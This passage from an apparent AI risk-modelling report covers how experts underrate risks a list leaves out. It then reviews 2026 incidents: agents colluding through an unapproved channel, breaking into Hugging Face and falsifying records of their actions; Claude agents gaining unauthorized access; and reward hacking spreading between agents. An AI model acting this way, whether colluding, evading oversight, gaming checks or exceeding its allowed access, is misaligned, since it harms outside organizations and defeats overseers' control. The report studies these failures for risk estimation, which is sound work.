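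Adding detail to a branch of the list made little difference, because people who saw only the branch's name could judge fairly well how important it would look in full. But splitting one branch into two raised the share of failures that people attributed to it by about 30%. For an AI risk model, the first finding suggests that a team with no time to model a gap it has identified should at least name that gap on the list before asking experts for estimates.

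### Why named causes gain weight

Three things could explain why people underrate what a list leaves out. They may judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call *availability*, and a missing branch brings no examples to mind. They may sort causes differently from the people who drew the tree. A corroded cable could belong under either the battery or the ignition, and a reader who sees no ignition branch can reasonably put it under the battery. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

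Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these three explanations separately by asking people to think of causes, asking people to sort causes into categories, and varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse when the designers could not eliminate them. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. If this holds for AI experts, telling them that a list is only a rough draft will do little to raise their estimates of what it omits.

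*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, gives a more general account. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and a description that names specific possibilities usually seems more probable than one that covers them without naming them. Naming them is called *unpacking*. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, gives the formula. If s(A) is the support that a person sees for hypothesis A, and s(Ā) is the support for its alternative, the person's judged probability of A is

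P(A, Ā) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(Ā))

Suppose an expert is judging which capability will be behind the next serious AI-enabled attack. The expert assigns a support of 6 to the capabilities on a list and 2 to "something else", so the probability of "something else" is 2/8, or 25%. A colleague then names three capabilities that "something else" already included: persuasion, laboratory coaching and coordination among agents. The expert assigns these supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, and assigns 0.5 to whatever is left. Capabilities outside the original list now have a total support of 4, so their probability rises to 4/10, or 40%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about AI systems.

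*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a study in which 52 physicians in Tel Aviv were given a description of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the three that were left unnamed.

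When there were only two outcomes, the estimates added up to almost 100%. Among 149 medical students, those who estimated the chance that a patient would survive the hospital stay gave an average of 78%, and those who estimated the chance that the same patient would die gave 21%. So people overrate what the question spells out, rather than whatever they have to estimate. A developer may therefore get consistent answers to "Is an important capability missing from this list?" and "Is this list complete?", though both answers could still be wrong by the same amount.

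### How the number of boxes changes the answer

The layout of a questionnaire can have a similar effect. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), by Fox and Clemen, proposes that people start by giving every category on a form the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the form divides up the possibilities, a bias called *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, were also susceptible.

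Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat an expert's answer as a weighted average that includes the expert's underlying belief, an effect of the partition, and the expert's answers to earlier questions. If we ignore the earlier questions, a simple version is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

where n is the number of categories and w is the weight on an equal split.

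Suppose an expert believes that untested capabilities account for 40% of the risk from a new AI system, and that w, the weight the expert's answer gives to an even split across the boxes on the form, is 0.5. If the form has two boxes, "tested capabilities" and "everything else", the expert gives "everything else" 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50%, or 45%. If the form instead divides the tested capabilities into nine boxes, "everything else" covers the same capabilities as before but is now one box in ten, so it gets 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. A better-informed expert with a w of 0.2 would answer 42% and 34%.

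AI risk models are likely to use the second kind of form, because their makers know far more about the tested capabilities and can divide them more finely. But the bias can also make experts overstate the risk from untested capabilities. An expert who believes that these account for only 5% of the risk would answer 27.5% if w is 0.5 and the form has two boxes.

The evidence for partition dependence is fairly good, though the effect may be smaller than early studies suggested. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely the hottest day was to be Sunday, which suggests seven. In another of their studies, which used a job application, the median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more. Ding and Feldman (2025),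 in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the experiments with 603 Americans. The effect on judged probabilities appeared in most of the scenarios but was weaker, and they found no consistent support for an effect on a choice between two options. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists the result as mixed.

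### Spelling out the catch-all

If people underrate what they do not see, an obvious remedy is to show it to them. Redelmeier and colleagues tried this with 59 junior doctors at Stanford, who read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they put "none of the above" at 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and put these three and "none of the above" at 69% combined. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

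Unpacking can also change medical recommendations. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether a woman with a fever and a headache needed a brain scan. 20% recommended the scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also mentioned four more serious possibilities.

The method worked because the researchers knew which diagnoses were missing. An AI team can use it for untested capabilities it can name, but not for ones it hasn't thought of. The doctors' longer list still ended with "none of the above", which they may have underrated too. Each time a team adds capabilities to its list, a new catch-all remains, and experts estimate it with the same bias.

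Hill's study of search and rescue planners is the closest match to the AI problem, because these planners routinely estimate a catch-all. When someone is lost in the wilderness, the planners draw a search area on a map and divide it into segments. They then estimate the probability that the person is in each segment, and the probability that the person is in the "rest of the world" outside the area. According to Hill, when searchers don't find a lost person in a reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

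A low starting value for the rest of the world helps explain the delay. Suppose teams search the whole area twice, each time with a 50% chance of finding the person if he is there, and find nothing. If the planners began with a 20% probability that he was elsewhere, that probability has risen to 50%, and they will probably look further afield. If they began with 5%, it has risen to only 17%.

Hill gave 32 experienced planners a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the probabilities that he was inside and outside the search area. Half of them then considered five ways he could have left, one at a time, and the other half considered five segments inside the area. Everyone then repeated the first two estimates.

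| Planners considered | Outside: first estimate | Outside: final estimate | Sum of the five separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ways of leaving the area | 19% | 22% | 72% |
| Five segments inside the area | 16% | 14% | 107% |

The planners who thought about how the hunter could have left raised their overall estimate by only a few percentage points. But the probabilities they gave to the five ways of leaving added up to almost four times their original estimate. An analyst who wants a value for this catch-all could defend either 22% or 72%. Because the case was fictional, there is no real outcome to check which is closer.

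The 72% is almost certainly too high, because the five segments inside the area got more than 100% by themselves. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. If we scale the two sums down so that together they add up to 100%, the rest of the world gets 72/179, or about 40%, roughly twice what the planners first estimated. This is only a rough illustration because the two sums come from different people, but analysts could use the same method to unpack the catch-all without biasing the estimate toward it.

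Experience did not seem to help. Of the 16 planners who had planned the most searches, 8 raised their estimate for whichever possibility they had just examined in detail, compared with 3 of the other 16, though this difference could be chance. Estimating the total first did not prevent inconsistency either. All 32 planners estimated the total before they saw the parts, and 25 then gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their total. Asking for the total first is still worthwhile because it lets the analyst see the inconsistency.

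Hill suggests that planners could begin by listing the ways the missing person might have left the search area. But this might make them give up on the area too early, and searchers sometimes walk past the person they are looking for. As a compromise, half the team could list ways the person might still be in the area, while the other half lists ways the person might have left. An AI developer could similarly ask some experts to list ways a system might be dangerous that no test covers, ask others to go through the tested capabilities, and then bring the two groups together.

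### Correcting the numbers afterward

Analysts can also correct the answers instead of changing the questions. Prava and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the biases in a survey so that they can remove them. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also aims to reduce partition dependence. Both deal with continuous quantities, so applying the idea to a list of dangers would be new.

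A developer could estimate w in the simple formula by giving one group of experts the form with two boxes and a similar group the form with ten. If "everything else" gets 45% on the first form and 25% on the second, the 20-point gap equals w × (1/2 − 1/10), so w is 0.5. Solving the formula for the underlying belief then gives 40% from either answer. This corrects for the form's layout, but the 40% is still only what the experts believe, and they may never have thought of the capabilities that matter most.

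Correcting for omissions can also go too far. In the heart attack study, physicians' estimates for all four outcomes were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so naming an outcome had made the judgments worse. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by explaining how unlikely each possible leak is. Listeners may conclude only that more things could go wrong than they had realized. A workshop that spends a day imagining AI catastrophes could have the same effect on its participants.

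Asking experts for a range rather than a single number helps only if the range is wide enough. When people give limits that they are 98% sure contain the true value, the value should fall outside 2% of the time. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were independent, all seven would miss once in 128 attempts on average.

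The 1975 Reactor Safety Study used the same procedure to set limits. A committee that reviewed the study three years later was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not tell by how much.

### What it takes to become an expert on omissions

Some people may be much better at noticing omissions than others. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an engineer who judges a fault tree to be complete is probably relying on memories of earlier trees and what turned out to be missing from them. Someone who has seen many analysts forget maintenance errors will look for them. An unfamiliar kind of omission may go unnoticed, and the engineer then has to guess probabilities intuitively, which people do badly.

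Strigini gives three conditions for acquiring real expertise in such judgments. The person must have seen many cases that fairly represent the whole class, learned the right answers, and had evidence with some bearing on them. A veteran reviewer of nuclear risk models might meet all three, at least for common kinds of omission. Car mechanics meet them for faults in cars, which makes their poor performance on the shortened tree more troubling.

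Nobody has yet had the practice and feedback needed to judge reliably what an AI risk model leaves out. The first detailed quantitative models appeared only in December 2025, so reviewers have seen few of them and have had little time to learn what they missed. Forecasters of AI progress do eventually learn whether they were right, but they mostly forecast abilities that somebody had already defined. Experts in cybersecurity or virology know a great deal about particular steps in an attack, but that doesn't give them practice at judging how much of the danger from an AI system lies outside a list.

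Strigini also notes that an engineer's claim that a system will fall short of its target is easier to trust than a claim that it will almost never fail. The engineer may well have seen projects fall short in the same way, but we should ask whether the engineer has observed enough such systems to know that one will almost never fail. By the same reasoning, an expert who points to a likely gap in a list of AI dangers deserves more trust than one who declares the list complete.

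### One question about the total, or many about the steps

Murray and colleagues ask experts about one narrow step of an attack at a time. A critic argues that it would be better to show the experts everything known about the system and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Benchmark scores are a small part of that information, and the critic doubts that they reveal much about the likely impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview.

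The critic's main point is that an expert who estimates a single step cannot account for considerations that could each change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If the damage becomes severe, companies and governments will respond. AI systems may also make entirely new kinds of attack possible. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this. The critic adds that experts who agree on every step may still disagree about the total. If so, they must disagree with the structure of the model, and their agreement on the steps hides this.

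SaferAI's modelers reply that experts at their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. A standard textbook on elicitation cites research from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions produced better judgments than a single overall question, though the modelers concede that these results may not apply to AI. They also worry that experts who answer one broad question will each imagine a different scenario, so nobody could tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. Developers choosing safeguards also need to know which steps contribute most to the risk, and a total alone would not show this.

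The modelers accept that combining the answers may lose what they gained by asking detailed questions. They have not compared this method with direct estimation, but they say they would like to use both in the future and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones.

Experts answering narrow questions can allow for unlisted skills only within a step, because they cannot add a step or a scenario. A direct question about the total covers the unmeasured remainder without naming it, and students, mechanics, doctors and search planners all gave too little weight to missing items that weren't named. An expert who has just spent weeks estimating the steps of nine scenarios would be especially likely to picture those nine when asked for a total.

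Comparing a detailed model with the experts' direct estimate can be an unreliable way to measure the risk from unknown causes, because people's estimates for the parts often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If the model gives a 5% chance of a serious attack and the direct estimate is 8%, Everett and Dezfuli's formula gives unknown causes a probability of about 3%. But if the model gives 12% and the direct estimate is 8%, the formula gives a negative probability. The model could still be missing causes in that case, and the negative result would mean that naming the causes had raised the experts' estimates by more than the unnamed causes added.

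The direct question is probably the better starting point for estimating the total, provided that the experts first try to list what the model leaves out. The narrow questions are better for finding where the known risk comes from. An analyst could not defend a value for the remainder based on either kind of question without other evidence.

### Published estimates of unforeseen risk

Few experts have published an estimate of the risk from dangers that nobody has foreseen. The best-known is from Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance that unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. Ord's estimate is 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 for all risks together.

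Unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of Ord's total, which corresponds to a margin ratio of 0.25. NASA's analysts recommend a ratio between 1 and 9 for new systems. The two are not directly comparable, because Ord's named categories are very broad. "Unaligned AI", for instance, covers many mechanisms that nobody has worked out, whereas each cause in a spacecraft's fault tree is a specific failure. Broader categories leave less risk to be counted as unforeseen.

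Ord offers these figures as personal judgments and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true danger from unforeseen risks were three times his estimate, it would match his estimate for AI. His estimate for unforeseen risks also covers every technology people may develop in a century, so it is weak evidence of what benchmarks miss in one AI system.

The largest recent survey of AI risk has no comparable number. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 experts assessed 24 named risks from an existing taxonomy, and the published findings include no estimate for risks outside those 24. The experts ranked one of the 24, "dangerous capabilities", among the five most severe. This category is broad enough to include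 some abilities that no test covers, and one expert called such capabilities "difficult to predict and control". But the survey doesn't separate the capabilities that experts had in mind from those they could not describe.

The survey also shows why adding up a long list is risky. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments take no further measures. If these 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few events, it could be as low as 10%. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, including more than $100 billion in damage, so a high total is not absurd. Still, its figures don't show how many experts would have given 85% if asked about the total directly.

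### How far the results apply to AI

In all the experiments, people gave causes a smaller share when a list left them out than when it named them. This was true of both students and professionals, and in car repair, medicine and wilderness search. An AI expert who reads a list of tested capabilities and then estimates the share of risk from everything else will probably set that share too low.

The expert's estimate of total AI risk could still be too high, because vivid dangers can seem more likely than they are. In another study that Slovic and colleagues report, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. If experts similarly overestimate the AI dangers they can picture, their total could be too high even if they give the remainder too small a share.

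The size of the correction is much harder to judge. Spelling out the missing causes multiplied the estimate for the catch-all by 1.4 for the Stanford doctors, 2.1 for the mechanics, 3.3 and 2.7 for the two groups of students, and 3.8 for the search planners. These factors depend on how much the researchers had taken off the list, so they give little reason to multiply an expert's catch-all for AI by 2 or 3. If the researchers had removed only mischief from the car's fault tree, "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 12.9%, and a student who ignored the change completely would have been too low by a factor of only 1.7.

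The fraction of the missing weight that people move to "other" might be a more stable measure. It was between 16% and 41% in the car study. Even if AI experts moved a fraction in this range, we couldn't calculate the true share from their answers. Suppose they attribute 10% of the risk to unlisted capabilities. If the list is nearly complete and they would have answered 10% anyway, no correction is needed. If the whole 10% is their response to missing capabilities, and they moved only 16% of the missing weight, the true share is more than 60%. We can't tell which case applies without knowing how much is missing from the list, which is what we asked the experts to estimate.

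The causes missing from the lists in the experiments were also familiar. Every mechanic has seen a faulty ignition, and the doctors knew about appendicitis, so a reminder was enough for them to recall these causes. Experts can't be reminded of a capability that nobody has described, so they would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often AI systems have surprised people before. None of these experiments tested how well people use such evidence.

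## How often dangerous AI capabilities have appeared before any test for them

Experts are poor at judging what a list leaves out, but analysts might be able to estimate it from the record of AI development. If they knew how often dangerous capabilities had appeared before anyone tested for them, they could use that frequency as a base rate for those that no test measures, much as NASA's analysts took margin ratios from the history of rockets. The record for AI is short, consisting of audits of benchmark coverage, a group of incidents from 2026, a few controlled trials and some forecasts with dates.

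### What existing tests cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much was already known about the risk each one tests. Of these, 170 (81%) test for predefined risks with known triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts that have defeated safeguards before. Another 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers understand only in outline. Five cover problems that machine learning specialists have documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as failures on data unlike the training data. Only two look for behavior that nobody had predicted, one by using language models to write new test questions and the other by letting several AI agents interact.

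These are shares of benchmarks, and the corresponding shares of risk could be very different. If predefined risks made up 99% of the danger, 81% of the benchmarks would be too small a share for them. The last category is bound to be small, because anyone who writes a test for a specific behavior has already thought of it. A more useful finding is that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Anyone who builds a risk model on one of the other 138 has to work out the omissions themselves.

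*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares six well-known benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out what the AI Act requires of developers. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioral tendencies that matter for large-scale risks. Prandi and colleagues had a language model label 194,955 questions from the benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies each one tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts. The table shows some of the results.

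| Item on the EU list | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
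| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or failed coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

Even the first row's count is too high, because most of its questions only describe a picture in words. Without that row, questions that test any listed capability make up about 1% of the total.

The audit probably makes the gap look larger than it was. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and left out coding benchmarks and specialized tests of dangerous skills. Some of those tests already existed, including RE-Bench, which measured skill at AI research, and RepliBench, which measured abilities that a system would need to copy itself. So the benchmarks that developers report most widely have no questions on three of the 13 capabilities (23%), but other testers had begun to measure at least two of those three. The gap mattered within a year for the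 two items about how AI systems behave toward one another.

### A group of agents breaks into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored them. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

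Researchers had measured parts of this beforehand. ExploitGym measured skill at breaking into software. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes METR's earlier work detecting and cataloging *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a good score by cheating on the task. The EU list had named collusion between AI systems. But OpenAI's published account mentions no earlier test of whether agents meant to be separate would find one another and cooperate.

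That account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows roughly how long the test lagged behind the behavior. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training, and an agent got onto the internet without permission on May 26. One team inside OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the activity was. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and July 12, and a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym only after that discovery, between 10 and 15 weeks after the first sign of the behavior.

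An earlier test might have missed the problem anyway. The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, so a test under those conditions could have given a reassuring result. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the investigators had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behavior, an advantage that a monitor built in June would not have had.

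Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) how wrong her expectations were. After reading OpenAI's first announcement, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She underestimated how much the agents communicated and how willing they were to risk failing their own tasks for the group. She thought they wanted the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to get those. She also did not expect them to work on falsifying the records of their own actions, which they managed on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The publicly known cases from six months earlier typically involved one agent that changed a test or opened an answer file.

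Unapproved cooperation among agents had therefore been identified as a gap before the attack. But a specialist who knew an attack had happened failed to guess its form, so anyone who drew a node for "collusion" in 2025 would probably have given it far too low a value.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks alone

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, each involving a single agent, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while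 collecting material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a security failure and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the reports it publishes with new models, so the behavior was less surprising than the access. A reader of those reports could have known about the tendencies but would have had no estimate of how often they would lead to a real break-in.

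The UK AI Security Institute saw a related problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. The test was designed to measure skill at retrieving protected data, not whether the model would stay within scope.

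Less serious cases followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but removes one way to discover what an agent does on real websites.

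The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more similar incidents, across all the major AI companies, that METR had documented in an earlier report. Counting only the famous cases will therefore give too low a total.

### Cheating that tests of single agents miss

A test can fail to measure a capability or tendency if it uses the wrong setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was faulty. An agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the check, or report the fault.

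When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. Of those who saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and that the check had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All these agents ran the same model. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

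A risk modeler who had only the result for single agents would badly underestimate cheating in a group. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating independently. On average about one will cheat, and the chance that at least one does is 69%. If the check accepts any cheat, every agent sees it, and 94% then cheat too, the expected number of cheats in the next round is about ten.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

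Vaid also found limits to the spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty check, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show how strongly cheating can spread once it begins, but provide little evidence about how often it begins in ordinary use.

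Vaid published the experiments in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. They suggest why years of testing agents one at a time had given so little warning, but they do not explain the attack itself, in which the agents had far more freedom. A few other research groups also found in 2026 that cheating can pass between agents, so this gap in testing was starting to close by then.

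### Written virology tests and laboratory work

In biology, models' test scores rose faster than their practical effect. The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in April 2025, covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. It is designed to measure some of the practical knowledge that ordinary exams miss. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

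If the score measured practical help, beginners with access to such a model should have done much better in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

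Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the main result could hardly have shown a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is compatible with AI being a slight hindrance or a large help, but it makes it hard to believe that a model that outscores virologists on written tests can bring a beginner up to their level.

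A modeler who used the written test to estimate hands-on help would probably have overestimated the risk from mid-2025 models. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

Programming is another area where test scores made AI look more useful than it was. In an early 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on software they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are long out of date, and the trial did not measure misuse. But a base rate for dangerous surprises has to come from a record that includes cases where AI did worse than expected, because the record would otherwise be one-sided.

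### Forecasts and actual dates

AI models have mostly reached high test scores earlier than forecasters expected. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most did not expect this before 2030, but tests with o3 indicated that it had already happened by April 2025.

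AI also progressed faster in mathematics than forecasters expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median forecaster with a strong track record expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasters can expect a test score too late without underestimating the danger. The median expert in the biosecurity study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. The laboratory trial later found that models of about that level gave beginners no clear benefit. So the experts may have expected the score too late but also overestimated how much it would raise the risk, two errors that partly cancel. If so, correcting only the date would make the overall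 estimate worse.

These forecasts, like most about AI, were about abilities that somebody had already defined. Forecasts about less well-defined dangers are harder to score. For example, in August 2026 Cotra wrote that AI agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. The deadline falls at the end of February 2027, but an agent could have that ability without using it, and a successful hidden operation might never be recorded.

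### SaferAI's judgment about novel scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues judged that novel scenarios were probably "a fairly small part of the risk universe" over the next 12 months. The events of 2026 allow at least a rough check on that claim.

Experts had suggested to them that a novel scenario might involve a new kind of attacker, such as an AI agent, striking a new kind of target, such as self-driving vehicles, by a new method, such as a computer worm that runs on AI. About seven months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without any human attacker directing them. The attacker was new, but the target was an ordinary technology company, and the agents broke in through leaked credentials and software flaws, as human attackers do.

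None of the nine cyber models that SaferAI published covers this event, because all of them begin with people who misuse AI. That is a fair limit for models of misuse, since an accident during testing is a different category of risk. But Murray and colleagues intend their method to apply to loss of control as well, and a decision about whether to deploy or even test a system has to consider both risks.

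Whether novel scenarios are a small part of the risk depends on what "part of the risk" means. Measured by damage so far, they probably were a small part. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. By comparison, SaferAI's ransomware scenario alone had a baseline of about $102 million in damage a year.

The answer is much less clear when measured by expected damage, because a rare but very large loss can outweigh many ordinary ones. If there were a 1% chance each year that agents acting on their own would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year, about the same as the ransomware baseline. These figures are invented, and the record of 2026 doesn't rule out values ten times higher or lower. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe the uncertainty about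 average damage but leave out the full spread of possible outcomes, and so are probably too low when a few extreme events account for much of the total. They would prefer to model such events separately.

The claim would have been easier to check if it had included a number and a unit, for example that scenarios outside the nine would cause less than 10% of the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2026. Events of the past year neither confirm nor refute the claim as worded. But a new kind of attacker did appear within those 12 months, so the claim is a weak reason for leaving the catch-all term at zero.

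### Why the record gives no clean base rate

Someone who wanted a base rate from all this would have to decide what to count. The Hugging Face attack could be one event, or 700 agents misbehaving, or four new capabilities (finding other agents, dividing up work, breaking into real systems and disguising the evidence). Each choice gives a different rate. The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic found four serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. In the UK institute's tests, 9 of 43 runs went beyond what the testers had allowed, which is about one in five. The two figures cover different behavior and differ by a factor of about 25 million, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything of the kind. A rate per opportunity would be more useful than either, but nobody has defined an opportunity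 for a capability that has no name. (Good-Turing estimates run into the same difficulty, since they depend on how the analyst sorts incidents into kinds.)

Whether an event counts as a surprise also depends on which list it is compared with. The Hugging Face attack was not a surprise compared with the EU's list of capabilities and tendencies, which included collusion, but it was one compared with the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues audited or with SaferAI's nine models. An analyst can therefore count zero surprises or one, depending on the list they choose. Even if everyone agreed on one surprise in a year, that count would tell us little about the rate. If surprises occur at random at a steady rate, one in a year is compatible with anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year (a 95% interval). The rate is probably not steady either, because AI development speeds up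 and changes direction.

**Capabilities that have not appeared.** Suppose analysts had named 20 dangerous capabilities a few years ago. Ten have since appeared, four of them before any test for them existed, and the other ten have not. Those four are 40% of the capabilities that appeared but only 20% of the list. Nobody keeps such a list, and news reports and incident databases contain only the capabilities that appeared. In the laboratory trial, researchers published evidence that a feared effect was small or absent, which is rare. When a test finds nothing, the result is usually reported in one line of a long document, if it is published at all.

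The number of incidents on record also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search found three cases, and the fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The wider search found no more, which is reassuring about incidents of the same type. But its first stage passed on only what showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could have missed a danger that left no such sign. For other companies, outsiders mostly know only what the companies chose to disclose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on loss of control as scattered and unevenly evaluated, with many tests that report performance without connecting it to that risk.

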